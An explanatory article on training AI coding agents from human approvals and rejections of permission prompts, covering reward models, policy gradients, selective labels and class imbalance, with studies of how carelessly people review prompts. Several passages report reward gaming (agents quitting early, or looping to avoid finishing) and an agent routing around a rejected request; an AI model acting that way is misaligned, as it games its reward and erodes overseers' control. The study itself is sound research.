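# Learning from human approvals and rejections: reward models, value functions and lopsided feedback

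## How approvals and rejections become training signals

Learning from approvals and rejections trains an AI system on the decisions of the people who supervise it. A person approves by accepting something the system has produced or proposes to do, and rejects by turning it down, blocking it or undoing it. (A refusal is when the model itself declines a request.) The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A designer usually writes the rule that assigns those rewards, but such rules often lead to unintended behavior. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, replaces the designer's rule with human judgments.

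### The running example

A coding agent is a language model that runs commands and edits files on a programmer's computer. In a hypothetical example, the agent asks for permission before running a command or modifying a file. It proposes 1,000 actions, and the programmer approves 970 and rejects 30. These proportions come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. Asking first is Claude Code's original default, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

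Each line of the log holds a situation, a proposed action and a decision. In one, the programmer has asked for a fix to a failing test, the agent proposes running the test suite, and the programmer approves. In another, the agent proposes a "hard reset", a command that discards all unsaved changes to the code, and the programmer rejects it.

This is unpaired feedback, because the programmer judges one action at a time. Much of the RLHF literature deals with paired feedback, in which a person picks the better of two outputs for the same prompt. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen output need not be correct, since it only has to beat the alternatives shown. An approval in the log, by contrast, means that the test run was acceptable, but leaves unknown whether some other command would have been better.

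### Terms and notation

The table defines the main terms, using *s* for the situation (or "state") and *a* for the action. It largely follows *Definitions*, the appendix to Lambert's book. The policy entry also matches Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, which defines a policy as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. Rewards of +1 and −1 are the simplest choice, but not the only one.

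| Term | Notation | Instance from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability | π(a ∣ s) | With a failing test in front of it, the agent gives "run the test suite" a probability of 0.6 |
| Log-probability: the natural logarithm of that probability | log π(a ∣ s) | log 0.6 ≈ −0.51 |
| Reward: a number that scores an action | r(s, a) | +1 for each approval, −1 for each rejection |
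| Value function: an estimate of total future reward, from a state (V) or from taking an action in a state (Q) | V(s), Q(s, a) | Partway through a task the agent can expect four more approvals and one rejection, so V(s) = 3 |
| Baseline: a number subtracted from every reward before a policy update | r − b | The average reward, (970 − 30) / 1,000 = 0.94 |
| On-policy data: data produced by the current policy | a ~ π_now | The 1,000 decisions, before any training on them |
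| Off-policy data: data produced by an older or different policy | a ~ π_old | The same decisions, once training has changed the agent |
| Replay: training again on stored past decisions | (s, a, r) ~ D | Drawing the 30 rejections from the stored log D a month later |

### What each use of the log produces

Developers can use the log to fit a reward model, update the policy or update a value function. These three have different outputs, although all can start from the same language model.

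A reward model takes a situation and an action and returns a score. The usual construction, in Lambert's account, adds a small layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number instead of the next word. With unpaired labels, that number can stand for the probability *p* that the programmer would approve. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss

−[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ],

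where *y* is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. If the model gives the hard reset a 0.97 chance of approval, the rejection costs it −log 0.03, about 3.5; the same forecast for the test run costs about 0.03. Lambert presents this loss for answers marked correct or incorrect, and the form carries over to approvals and rejections, though class imbalance, with one label far outnumbering the other, makes the fit harder.

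Paired feedback needs a different loss. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers action 1 to action 2 as σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the actions' scores and σ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Because the formula uses only the difference between the scores, adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. A score of −2 from a paired reward model therefore does not mean that a person would reject the action. Unlike a model of approval probabilities, a paired reward model has no built-in line between acceptable and unacceptable.

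Kaufmann and colleagues list practical advantages of fitting a reward model first. Engineers can test the model by itself before any policy depends on it. It can also score actions that nobody has reviewed, so 1,000 human decisions might supply rewards for 100,000 further proposals. But the policy then learns from predictions of what the programmer would approve, including the wrong ones.

The policy outputs probabilities over possible actions. Updating the policy changes what the agent tends to do, and the rewards used in the update can come directly from the log or from a reward model.

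A value function returns a forecast. Where the reward model scores the command now on the screen, the value function estimates everything still to come. Installing an unfamiliar package may earn an approval today and lead to a string of rejected repairs tomorrow; its reward is +1 and its value may be below zero. Training compares each forecast with what happened next, using the quantity

r + V(s′) − V(s),

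where s′ is the situation after the action. (The general formula discounts later rewards, but Lambert notes that RLHF for language models usually leaves the discount out.) Suppose the forecast was 3, the programmer then rejected the hard reset, and the forecast for the remainder of the task is now 2. The new target is −1 + 2 = 1. That is 2 below the old forecast, and training moves V(s) part of the way down.

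All this treats the programmer's decision as a reward, which earlier researchers did not always do. Kaufmann and colleagues contrast this approach with two older methods. TAMER takes a person's feedback as a sample of the best achievable action value, Q. If so, a rejection of the hard reset already includes the damage to come, and adding later penalties counts the same harm twice. COACH takes feedback as a sample of the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. A supervisor could then approve a clumsy command from a beginner agent but reject the same command once the agent usually does better. A click on "approve" or "reject" does not show whether the person is giving a reward, an action value or an advantage.

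### The policy-gradient update

The basic rule for changing the policy is short:

Δθ = α · r(s, a) · ∇ log π(a ∣ s)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, Δθ for the change to them, and α for the step size, a small positive number. Moving the parameters along the gradient, ∇ log π(a ∣ s), makes the action more likely. The rule multiplies the gradient by the reward and takes a small step in the resulting direction. The approved test run has a reward of +1, so the step makes that command more likely. The hard reset has a reward of −1, so the step makes it less likely. A reward of zero leaves the parameters unchanged.

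The logarithm enters for a reason. The aim is to raise the policy's expected reward in a given situation, which is the sum over actions of π(a ∣ s) · r(s, a). Its gradient is the sum of r(s, a) · ∇π(a ∣ s). By the chain rule ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, and the gradient becomes

Σ π(a ∣ s) · r(s, a) · ∇ log π(a ∣ s).

That is an average over actions drawn from the policy, so a sample of the commands the agent issued gives an estimate without a list of every possible command.

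Logarithms also suit language models because a command is a string of tokens, the word fragments a model emits one at a time. The probability of the whole string is the product of the token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. In the simpler algorithms, every token receives the same score. If the agent proposes a single line that runs the tests and then wipes a folder, one rejection makes both the harmless and the harmful parts less likely. Lambert explains that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains a value function alongside the policy partly to avoid this, because the value function produces a separate estimate for each token.

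Most practical versions replace r with r − b, where b is a baseline that does not depend on the action. Subtracting b makes individual updates less noisy but leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the extra terms cancel. If b is the average reward in the log, 0.94, each approval counts as +0.06 and each rejection as −1.94, so the 970 approvals and the 30 rejections carry equal total weight, 58.2 on each side. Rejections would still count as negative if they were recorded as 0 instead of −1, because the average would be 0.97 and each rejection would enter the update as −0.97.

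Some popular algorithms compute the baseline from several answers to the same prompt. That isn't possible here because the log contains only one proposed action per situation. The baseline has to be either an average over many different situations, as above, or a learned value function.

### Fresh data and old data

The derivation assumes that the actions come from the policy being trained, which is true of the logged actions only until the first update. If training raises the probability of the test run from 0.6 to 0.75, the log still contains test runs at the old rate, so an average over the log describes the old policy.

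The standard correction multiplies each term by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, here 0.75 / 0.6 = 1.25. Large ratios can cause destructive jumps in the policy, so PPO limits the ratio's influence to a narrow band around 1. Lambert notes that work on preference data also uses "on-policy" more loosely, to cover output from the current family of models. A log from last month's version of the agent might count as on-policy in that sense, though it is off-policy in the strict sense.

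Policy-gradient methods for language models mostly train on recent samples and then discard them. Other algorithms, such as deep Q-networks, which learn action values, keep past experience in a "replay buffer" and train on it repeatedly. Replay is appealing when there are only 30 rejections in 1,000 decisions, because each rejection can be used many times.

### Two meanings of "negative reinforcement"

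In psychology, negative reinforcement strengthens a behaviour by taking away something unpleasant. Macmillan's *Skinner's Experiments*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of aspirin, which relieves a headache and so makes the person more likely to take it next time. *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* explains to animal trainers, who often confuse negative reinforcement with punishment, that "negative" means subtraction. A programmer who clicks "approve" to get rid of a prompt, and clicks sooner the next time, is a fair example of negative reinforcement in this sense.

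Recent machine-learning papers use "negative reinforcement" to mean nearly the reverse of what it means in psychology. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems that a program marked right or wrong. Their "negative sample reinforcement" trains a model only on its wrong answers, giving each a reward of −1 to make it less likely. A psychologist would more likely call this punishment, which the neuroscience paper *Medial prefrontal cortex suppresses reward-seeking behavior with risk of punishment* defines by its suppressive effect on behaviour.

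That paper also distinguishes an unpleasant event, a puff of air, from the mere absence of a reward. It suggests that a missing reward may not punish the action and may instead reinforce doing nothing. The policy-gradient rule makes a similar distinction, since a reward of −1 makes an action less likely and a reward of 0 has no effect, but this no longer holds once a baseline is subtracted from the reward.

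From here on, "penalty" means a negative reward. The one exception is the "KL penalty", the standard name for a term that many RLHF systems use to discourage the policy from drifting away from a frozen copy of its starting point. It doesn't come from human rejections.

### What a rejection leaves open

Approvals and rejections have opposite signs in the update rule, but an approval shows something to do, while a rejection only rules out one thing and leaves the alternatives open.

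Suppose that, before the rejection, the agent's probabilities were 0.50 for the hard reset, 0.30 for setting the changes aside, 0.15 for saving them, and 0.05 for deleting the whole folder and starting again. If training reduces the reset's probability to zero and the ratios among the other actions stay the same, their probabilities become 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Deleting the folder is now twice as likely, although it destroys the same unsaved work and the programmer never approved it. If the programmer had instead approved setting the changes aside, the update would have had a specific action to make more likely, but it would also have taken probability from saving them, which may have been just as good.

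Training on approvals alone does not reliably teach a model to rule out bad options. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found that training only on correct answers did not significantly lower the likelihood of plausible wrong ones, while training on wrong answers as negative examples made the model better at identifying them. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions with an answer key, where ruling out one option leaves a short, known list of alternatives, whereas a coding agent's alternatives are open-ended.

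## Judging what an approval or a rejection tells you

The update rule gives every approval the same reward and every rejection the same penalty, even though programmers read some commands carefully before approving them and only glance at others. Before training on the log, a developer needs a rough idea of how often programmers approve commands they would have rejected after a careful reading.

### How carefully people read permission prompts

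Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, the source of the running example's 97% approval rate. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through prompts without reading them.

The approval rate alone isn't enough to settle that. If 99 commands in 100 are harmless and useful, a programmer who reads every word will approve about 99% of them. Plans are also easier to object to, because a safe plan can still take the wrong approach, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for a better one. But the two rates limit how much a single decision can reveal. A label that comes out the same way 97% of the time carries at most 0.19 bits of information, compared with up to 0.96 bits for one that splits 61 to 39. One decision about a plan may therefore carry as much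 information as five decisions about commands.

Testing whether people read permission prompts requires inserting a command they should reject. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew it was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's decision. Approving it ran nothing dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

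Anthropic's announcement argues for its own product, an automated check that replaces most of these prompts, and a poor human score helps that argument. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, though people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The fall over a session is harder to interpret than the overall rate, because the announcement doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and they may have been less careful from the start.

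People did much better in a different setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated day of an agent's work on everyday tasks such as email and purchases. Of the 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who judged each action separately approved 96 of 238 such actions, so they caught about 60%. However, overreach is not the same as danger, and it made up more than a third of the prompts, which gave participants frequent reasons to stay alert, whereas Anthropic's testers met one bad command in a whole session.

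The surrounding interface mattered too. Another of Yan's groups first set standing rules for each kind of action, mostly choosing "ask me". The share of overreaching actions that this group then blocked was 20 percentage points lower. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in the group.

Programmers also report uneven attention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The paper warns designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may come from fatigue or a deadline.

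Reviewers' attention may also drift over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, from AI agents. Over 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code fell by 22% between the first tenth of reviews and the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same codebases fell over the period, so the reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general.

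Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved. The drop in comments does little to distinguish the two, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on.

### Working out the meaning of a click

Bayes' rule turns a catch rate into an estimate of what one click means:

P(dangerous ∣ approved) = P(approved ∣ dangerous) · P(dangerous) / P(approved)

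In Anthropic's study, people approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 command in 100 is dangerous and that people approve 99% of the safe ones.

Out of 100,000 commands, 1,000 are then dangerous, and people approve 864 of them and reject 136. Of the 99,000 safe commands, they approve 98,010 and reject 990. The dangerous share of approved commands is 864 / 98,874, or 0.87%, only slightly below the 1% among all commands. Among rejected commands it is 136 / 1,126, or about 12%. A rejection is much stronger evidence than an approval, but 88% of the rejected commands are safe.

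A rejection is strong evidence of danger only if people seldom reject safe commands. With the assumed rejection rates of 13.6% for dangerous commands and 1% for safe ones, a rejection multiplies the odds of danger by 0.136 / 0.01 = 13.6. If people rejected safe commands twice as often, it would multiply the odds by only 6.8. Under the assumed figures, people reject 1.1% of all commands, but Anthropic reports 3%. If the total is 3% and the other figures stay the same, people reject about 2.9% of safe commands, and the chance of danger after a rejection is only 4.5%.

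The table shows how far the answer moves, with 1 command in 100 dangerous throughout.

| Share of dangerous commands caught | Share of safe commands rejected | Danger after an approval | Danger after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% (all of Anthropic's testers) | 1% | 0.87% | 12% |
| 13.6% | 2.9% (to match the 3% overall rate) | 0.89% | 4.5% |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 1% | 0.96% | 4.8% |
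| 60% (as in Yan's study of overreach) | 1% | 0.41% | 38% |

The third row assumes that a tired programmer keeps rejecting safe commands at the same rate as before. If that rate instead falls in proportion to the catch rate, a late rejection is as informative as an early one, and only the approvals become less informative.

Using the second row's figures, the 1,000 decisions in the running example would include 10 dangerous commands. The programmer would have approved eight or nine of them and rejected the rest. Training with +1 and −1 would then reward most of the dangerous commands, and nearly all the penalties would go to safe ones.

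Rejecting a safe command can be reasonable. Two-thirds of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. One interviewee preferred to carry out justified deletions personally, so a rejection could mean that the deletion was right but the agent shouldn't do it. It can also be unclear how much a rejection covers. The same interviewee had rejected several requests from a coding agent, which then continued by another route, and couldn't tell whether the new route respected the earlier decision. A log that stores only the command and the click would record "don't read my password file" and "don't try anything that needs my password" identically. A reward model fitted to that log learns to predict clicks, which may be useful, but its score doesn't estimate how dangerous a command is.

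### Outcomes that nobody sees

Outcomes could correct some of these errors, but only for approved commands, because rejected ones never run. If an approved command wiped out a day's work, it was a bad command despite the approval. But nobody learns whether the rejected hard reset would have destroyed anything of value.

Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant, so the known outcomes come only from defendants whom a judge thought safe enough to release. Suppose *h* is 1 when an action does harm. A developer wants to know P(h = 1 ∣ s, a), but the log can only supply P(h = 1 ∣ s, a, approved). *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) draws the same distinction and points out that a model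 trained on the observed outcomes estimates a different quantity from the one its designers wanted.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) provides a rare measurement of the gap, using small loans in Spain. The lender had accepted 39,579 applications and rejected 18,047, and 39% of the accepted loans defaulted. It had also approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected, and 66% of those defaulted. A forecast based on the ordinary accepted loans would have been far too optimistic. Selection can't explain the whole difference, though. Even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the default rate across all the ordinary applications would have been only 58%, so the random sample must have differed in some other way.

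Whether a model can fill in the missing outcomes depends on what the person knew when deciding. If the decision rests only on recorded information, the model can estimate the missing outcomes from similar cases that were approved. Statisticians call such outcomes "missing at random". Suppose the programmer rejects about half of all hard resets, based only on the text on the screen. The approved half then shows what resets tend to do. But suppose the programmer rejects resets when there is unsaved work that the log doesn't mention, and approves them when there is nothing to lose. Every reset that runs is then harmless, and a model trained on the outcomes learns that resets are safe.

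The simplest remedy is to count every rejected case as a bad outcome, but the Bayes calculation suggests that this would mislabel most rejected commands. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) compare five approaches to denied-bail cases from Pennsylvania and ask which of them the law could accept. Kozodoi and colleagues found that guessing the outcomes of rejected applications improved their lending models only modestly. Correcting the evaluation helped more, and they estimated that it could raise profit by about 8% when the lender used it to decide how many loans to approve. Evaluation is also a problem for AI systems because the test data come from the decision process that the new system is supposed to improve, as D’Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

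Having several judges helps if cases reach them more or less at random. A defendant whom a strict judge detains then resembles one whom a lenient judge releases, so the second defendant's outcome is some evidence of what the first would have done if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this in an evaluation method called contraction. The method starts with the people whom the most lenient judge released and removes those the model rates riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The analyst can then compare how many of the remaining defendants fail to appear in court with the stricter judge's own record. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) applies the same idea to training. Programmers mostly supervise their own agents, so a software team would have to create the random assignment itself, for example by sending a random sample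 of prompts to a colleague.

Unlike courts and banks, a software team can also run a rejected command in a disposable copy of the project. That would show which files the reset destroys, but not whether the programmer still wanted them.

### How people teach with reward and punishment

The programmer in the running example is trying to get work done and trains the agent only as a by-product. Even when people set out to teach a machine, their feedback differs from the reward described in textbooks.

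Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The teachers could use the mouse to send any reward between −1 and +1 at any time. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive. The robot's improvement may explain some of this, but most teachers favoured positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly. The teachers may have wanted to encourage it. They may also have given up on negative rewards because the robot didn't visibly react to them.

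Many of them also used rewards as instructions. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the baking tray while it sat empty on the shelf, apparently to get the robot to pick it up. The learning algorithm, however, treated each reward as an evaluation of the robot's current situation. A programmer does something similar when approving a dull preparatory command for the sake of the next step.

A positive bias can teach an agent to avoid finishing. If most steps earn a positive reward and reaching the goal ends the task, an agent that maximises total reward does best by going round in circles. Knox and Stone (2015) call this the "positive circuits" problem in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*. At the log's average of 0.94 per action, a job done in 5 actions earns 4.7, and the same job done in 50 earns 47. Knox and Stone found that the problem arises when the agent gives full or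 nearly full weight to future rewards, as RLHF for language models usually does. In their experiments on tasks that end at a goal, agents that looked only a little way ahead did better. Letting the task continue past the goal also reduced the problem and sometimes removed it.

Whether people praise or punish an action can depend on what the learner did before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had online workers train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The workers rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (praise). The dog followed a script in which it was bad, alright or good for two rounds, depending on the group, and then took the same safe but roundabout path in the third round for every group. Workers rated the first step of that path +9.8 on average if they had seen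 a bad dog, −18.3 if they had seen an alright one and −10.8 if they had seen a good one.

MacGlashan and colleagues, who built COACH, explain this with the advantage. Suppose a bad action is worth 0, a clumsy one 2 and the best one 3. While the agent nearly always takes the bad action, V is close to 0, so the clumsy action has an advantage of about +2. Once the agent nearly always takes the best action, V is close to 3 and the clumsy action's advantage falls to about −1. Praise for the best action also shrinks towards zero as the agent adopts it, which matches earlier reports that trainers give less feedback as learning goes on.

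Treating such feedback as a fixed score can undo earlier training. In a test with a small wheeled robot, the researchers trained the TAMER algorithm to stay still near a ball by giving it many quick rewards, and later rewarded it once more for staying. The single reward was weaker than the earlier rewards combined, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying, and the robot drove off. In COACH, any positive reward makes the action more likely. The robot learned all five of its behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that learn from raw pixels in Minecraft.

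These findings may not carry over to permission prompts. People using a slider that runs from an electric shock to a treat are encouraged to compare the agent's behaviour with what it did earlier, while people answering a prompt decide whether one action may go ahead. If programmers judged an agent relative to its usual standard, they would become stricter as it improved, but the code reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed became more approving. Either way, people can approve an action at one time and reject the same action at another.

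### Silence as a signal

Users never approve or reject many actions. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that bypasses the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Recording every later command as an approval would count one click, perhaps weeks old, as hundreds of separate decisions.

Programmers can still interrupt the agent, so their silence is some evidence of approval if they are watching. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while the agents work, and 40% said they sometimes let agents run with little active monitoring. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted more often. An hour without an interruption from an experienced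 user may therefore be better evidence of approval than the same hour from a beginner who isn't watching.

What silence means depends on how often the person praises right moves and punishes wrong ones. MacGlashan and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm, SABL, which can learn how often a particular trainer gives explicit praise or punishment. If a trainer praises 90% of right moves and punishes 20% of wrong ones, silence follows 10% of the right moves and 80% of the wrong ones, so it is eight times as likely after a wrong move. With a trainer who praises 20% of right moves and punishes 90% of wrong ones, silence is eight times as likely after a right move. Silence carries almost no information when it comes from a programmer who stops 5% of bad actions and never stops a good one, because it follows 95% of the bad actions and all of the good ones.

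In COACH, silence leaves the policy unchanged. A developer who wants the same effect has to update only on actions that received feedback. Recording silence as 0 doesn't work, because subtracting the baseline would turn it into a penalty.

A code reviewer can approve a change, request changes or simply comment, and a comment is easy to mistake for a decision. More than half of the reviews in the study by Yu and colleagues neither approved nor requested changes, so counting them as either would make them outnumber the clear verdicts.

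In chat, someone who stops replying may have got the answer or given up. Replies are not much easier to use. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for implicit feedback, such as a follow-up message asking for clarification, in two large collections of real conversations. They then tested whether training on the content of that feedback, and not only on whether it was positive or negative, improved a model. It helped on a benchmark of short questions written by people, but not on one with longer, more complex questions. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) has a more hopeful title. If other models can't supply the information, noisy human feedback may still be worth collecting.

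### What to record in the log

The click and its command alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. The table lists five more fields, filled in for the rejected hard reset.

| Field | Example entry | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| What was shown | The full command and the agent's explanation, with no mention of unsaved changes | Facts on the screen from facts only the programmer knew |
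| Who judged | Programmer 14, at the 52nd prompt of the session | Strict from lenient people, fresh from tired ones, and people from standing rules |
| How long they took | 6 seconds from display to click | A reading from a reflex |
| The reason | "Save my changes first" | Danger from a poor fit with the task, and one action from a whole approach |
| What happened next | The agent saved the changes and reset again, and the programmer approved | Good approvals from bad ones, and a rejected action from its accepted replacement |

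Response time should be measured from when the prompt appears on the screen. Yu and colleagues instead measured from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed, and the median rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as comments became fewer. Most of that time was probably spent in a queue. For an override, the log should also record when the person stepped in.

Reasons are useful but take time to give. If every rejection opens a text box and every approval takes one click, people in a hurry will approve more. A few optional buttons ("dangerous", "not needed", "I'll do it myself", "wrong approach") are quicker, and a developer can ask for a fuller explanation on a small random sample of both approvals and rejections. Occasional harmless test prompts, like the swapped command in Anthropic's study, would show how far a given programmer's approvals can be trusted, provided that the developer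 marks them in the log and leaves them out of training.

The last field takes the longest to fill in because a programmer may approve a change and undo it an hour later, which is also a rejection. If logging stops when the programmer clicks to approve, the change stays in the data as an approval. A rejection doesn't specify what to do instead, but the next accepted action does. Together they form a pair that the programmer judged in nearly the same situation.

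## Training a reward model when one kind of feedback is rare

A developer can turn the log into training data for a reward model in two ways. The developer can pair each rejected command with the replacement that the programmer accepted next, which gives at most 30 pairs, or treat every decision separately, which gives 1,000 labels, 970 of them approvals.

### The two losses

Pairs suit the Bradley–Terry model. If the programmer rejected a⁻ and then accepted a⁺ in situation *s*, the loss is

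−log σ( r(s, a⁺) − r(s, a⁻) ).

Minimising this loss is ordinary maximum likelihood, as Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set out in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The loss is 0.13 when the accepted command scores 2 points higher and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

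A binary classifier suits feedback made up of single decisions. It produces a score *z*, converts it into a probability of approval, p = σ(z), and learns from the cross-entropy loss given earlier. The score is the log-odds of approval, log(p / (1 − p)), which is 3.48 when p is 97%, zero at 50% and −3.48 at 3%.

The pairwise loss ignores how strongly people preferred the winner. Afsharrad and colleagues trained a model on human comparisons graded from "significantly better" to "significantly worse", and it learned how large a score gap goes with each grade. It misranked 282 pairs on a benchmark where a plain Bradley–Terry model misranked 433. A permission log could supply similar grades if it recorded whether a rejected command was dangerous or merely unnecessary.

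A reward model may lose little accuracy when it is trained without pairs. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put outputs in the right order, and they offer ordinary binary classifiers as an alternative to Bradley–Terry models. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested the idea for *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They took a public set of paired comparisons, deleted one answer from each pair at random and trained a classifier on the rest. It was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. However, random deletion leaves roughly as many winners as losers, so the test doesn't show how well a classifier performs when 97% of the feedback is approvals.

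### Pairs that contrast the wrong thing

Every pair has one winner and one loser, so pairs can't be imbalanced the way single labels can. Scoring everything highly doesn't help a model either, because only the difference between the two scores counts. But pairs can still be lopsided in what they contrast. If an agent proposes two fixes for the same failing test, both may run the same command and differ only in the explanation. Thousands of such pairs would teach a reward model to judge explanations but almost nothing about commands.

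Liao, Li and colleagues (2024) documented a case with an earlier generation of models in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Label-Sensitive Reward for Natural Language Understanding*. The models had to classify short texts, for example as positive or negative film reviews, and give a rationale before the answer. In 75% to 95% of sampled pairs, depending on the task, the two responses gave the same answer and differed only in the rationale.

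Reward models trained in the usual way on these pairs scored a right answer above a wrong one only about 80% of the time. Reward models trained on pairs with different answers did so about 90% of the time, though they had an advantage because the test pairs resembled their training data. After policy training, the second approach improved the results by only 0.69 percentage points on average. GPT-4, not people, supplied the preferences.

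Training on the lopsided pairs did improve the rationales, according to GPT-4's comparisons, while training only on pairs with different answers did not. Adding the two reward models together kept most of both benefits. Before collecting more pairs, a developer should therefore count how many show each kind of difference, and add pairs for the kinds that are missing.

Each of the 30 pairs from the permission log consists of a rejected command and its replacement, so the pairs cover only the situations in which the agent went wrong. They leave out the 970 commands that the programmer approved at once.

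### What 970 approvals do to a classifier

A classifier that predicts approval for every command is right 97% of the time on the log. Suppose a second classifier flags 60% of the commands the programmer would reject and 5% of those the programmer would approve. It finds 18 of the 30 rejections and raises 48 or 49 false alarms. Its accuracy is lower, at 94%, even though the first classifier finds no rejections at all.

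The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how common each label is. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen approval above a randomly chosen rejection, with ties counting as half. The first classifier gets 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second gets 0.775. But AUROC doesn't measure what share of a classifier's flags are false alarms, which is 73% for the second classifier.

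Neither measure can make up for the shortage of rejections. If the developer sets aside a fifth of the log for testing, the test set contains about six rejections. A model that catches four of them has a catch rate of 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30% to 90%, and another 10,000 approvals would hardly narrow that interval.

The scores also absorb the base rate, which here is the overall share of approvals. Under the cross-entropy loss, each approval pushes a command's score up with strength 1 − p, and each rejection pushes the score down with strength p. If the model can't tell the commands apart, it settles where the pushes balance:

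970 × 0.03 = 30 × 0.97 = 29.1.

That happens at p = 0.97. This forecast is correct when nothing else is known about a command, but a command then has to look 32 times as typical of rejections as of approvals before the forecast drops to 50%.

Training also pushes a reward model towards the more common verdict when the model writes out its verdict and earns a reward for being right. Suppose it says "approve" with probability *q* whatever the command. Its expected reward on the log is 0.97q + 0.03(1 − q), which rises with *q*. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) derives this effect for models that judge machine-marked answers, and proves that a suitably weighted reward removes it. Here, dividing each reward by the frequency of the correct label would remove the effect, because the expected reward would become q + (1 − q) = 1 for every *q*.

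A larger example comes from mathematics, where process reward models score each step of a worked solution instead of only the final answer. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that in PRM800K, a dataset of solutions whose steps people marked, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. On a separate benchmark, one widely used classifier recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues blame the imbalance and a loss that treats every step separately. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the models they tested differ in other ways and one of them, GenPRM-7B, recognised 52% of correct steps and 74% of wrong ones.

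Approving wrong outputs is especially harmful when the reward model chooses among many candidates. Suppose an agent drafts a large number of commands and runs one that the reward model accepts. Let *g* be the share of good drafts, α the share of bad drafts that the model accepts and β the share of good drafts that it turns down. As the number of drafts grows, the chance that the chosen command is good approaches

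g(1 − β) / [ g(1 − β) + (1 − g)α ].

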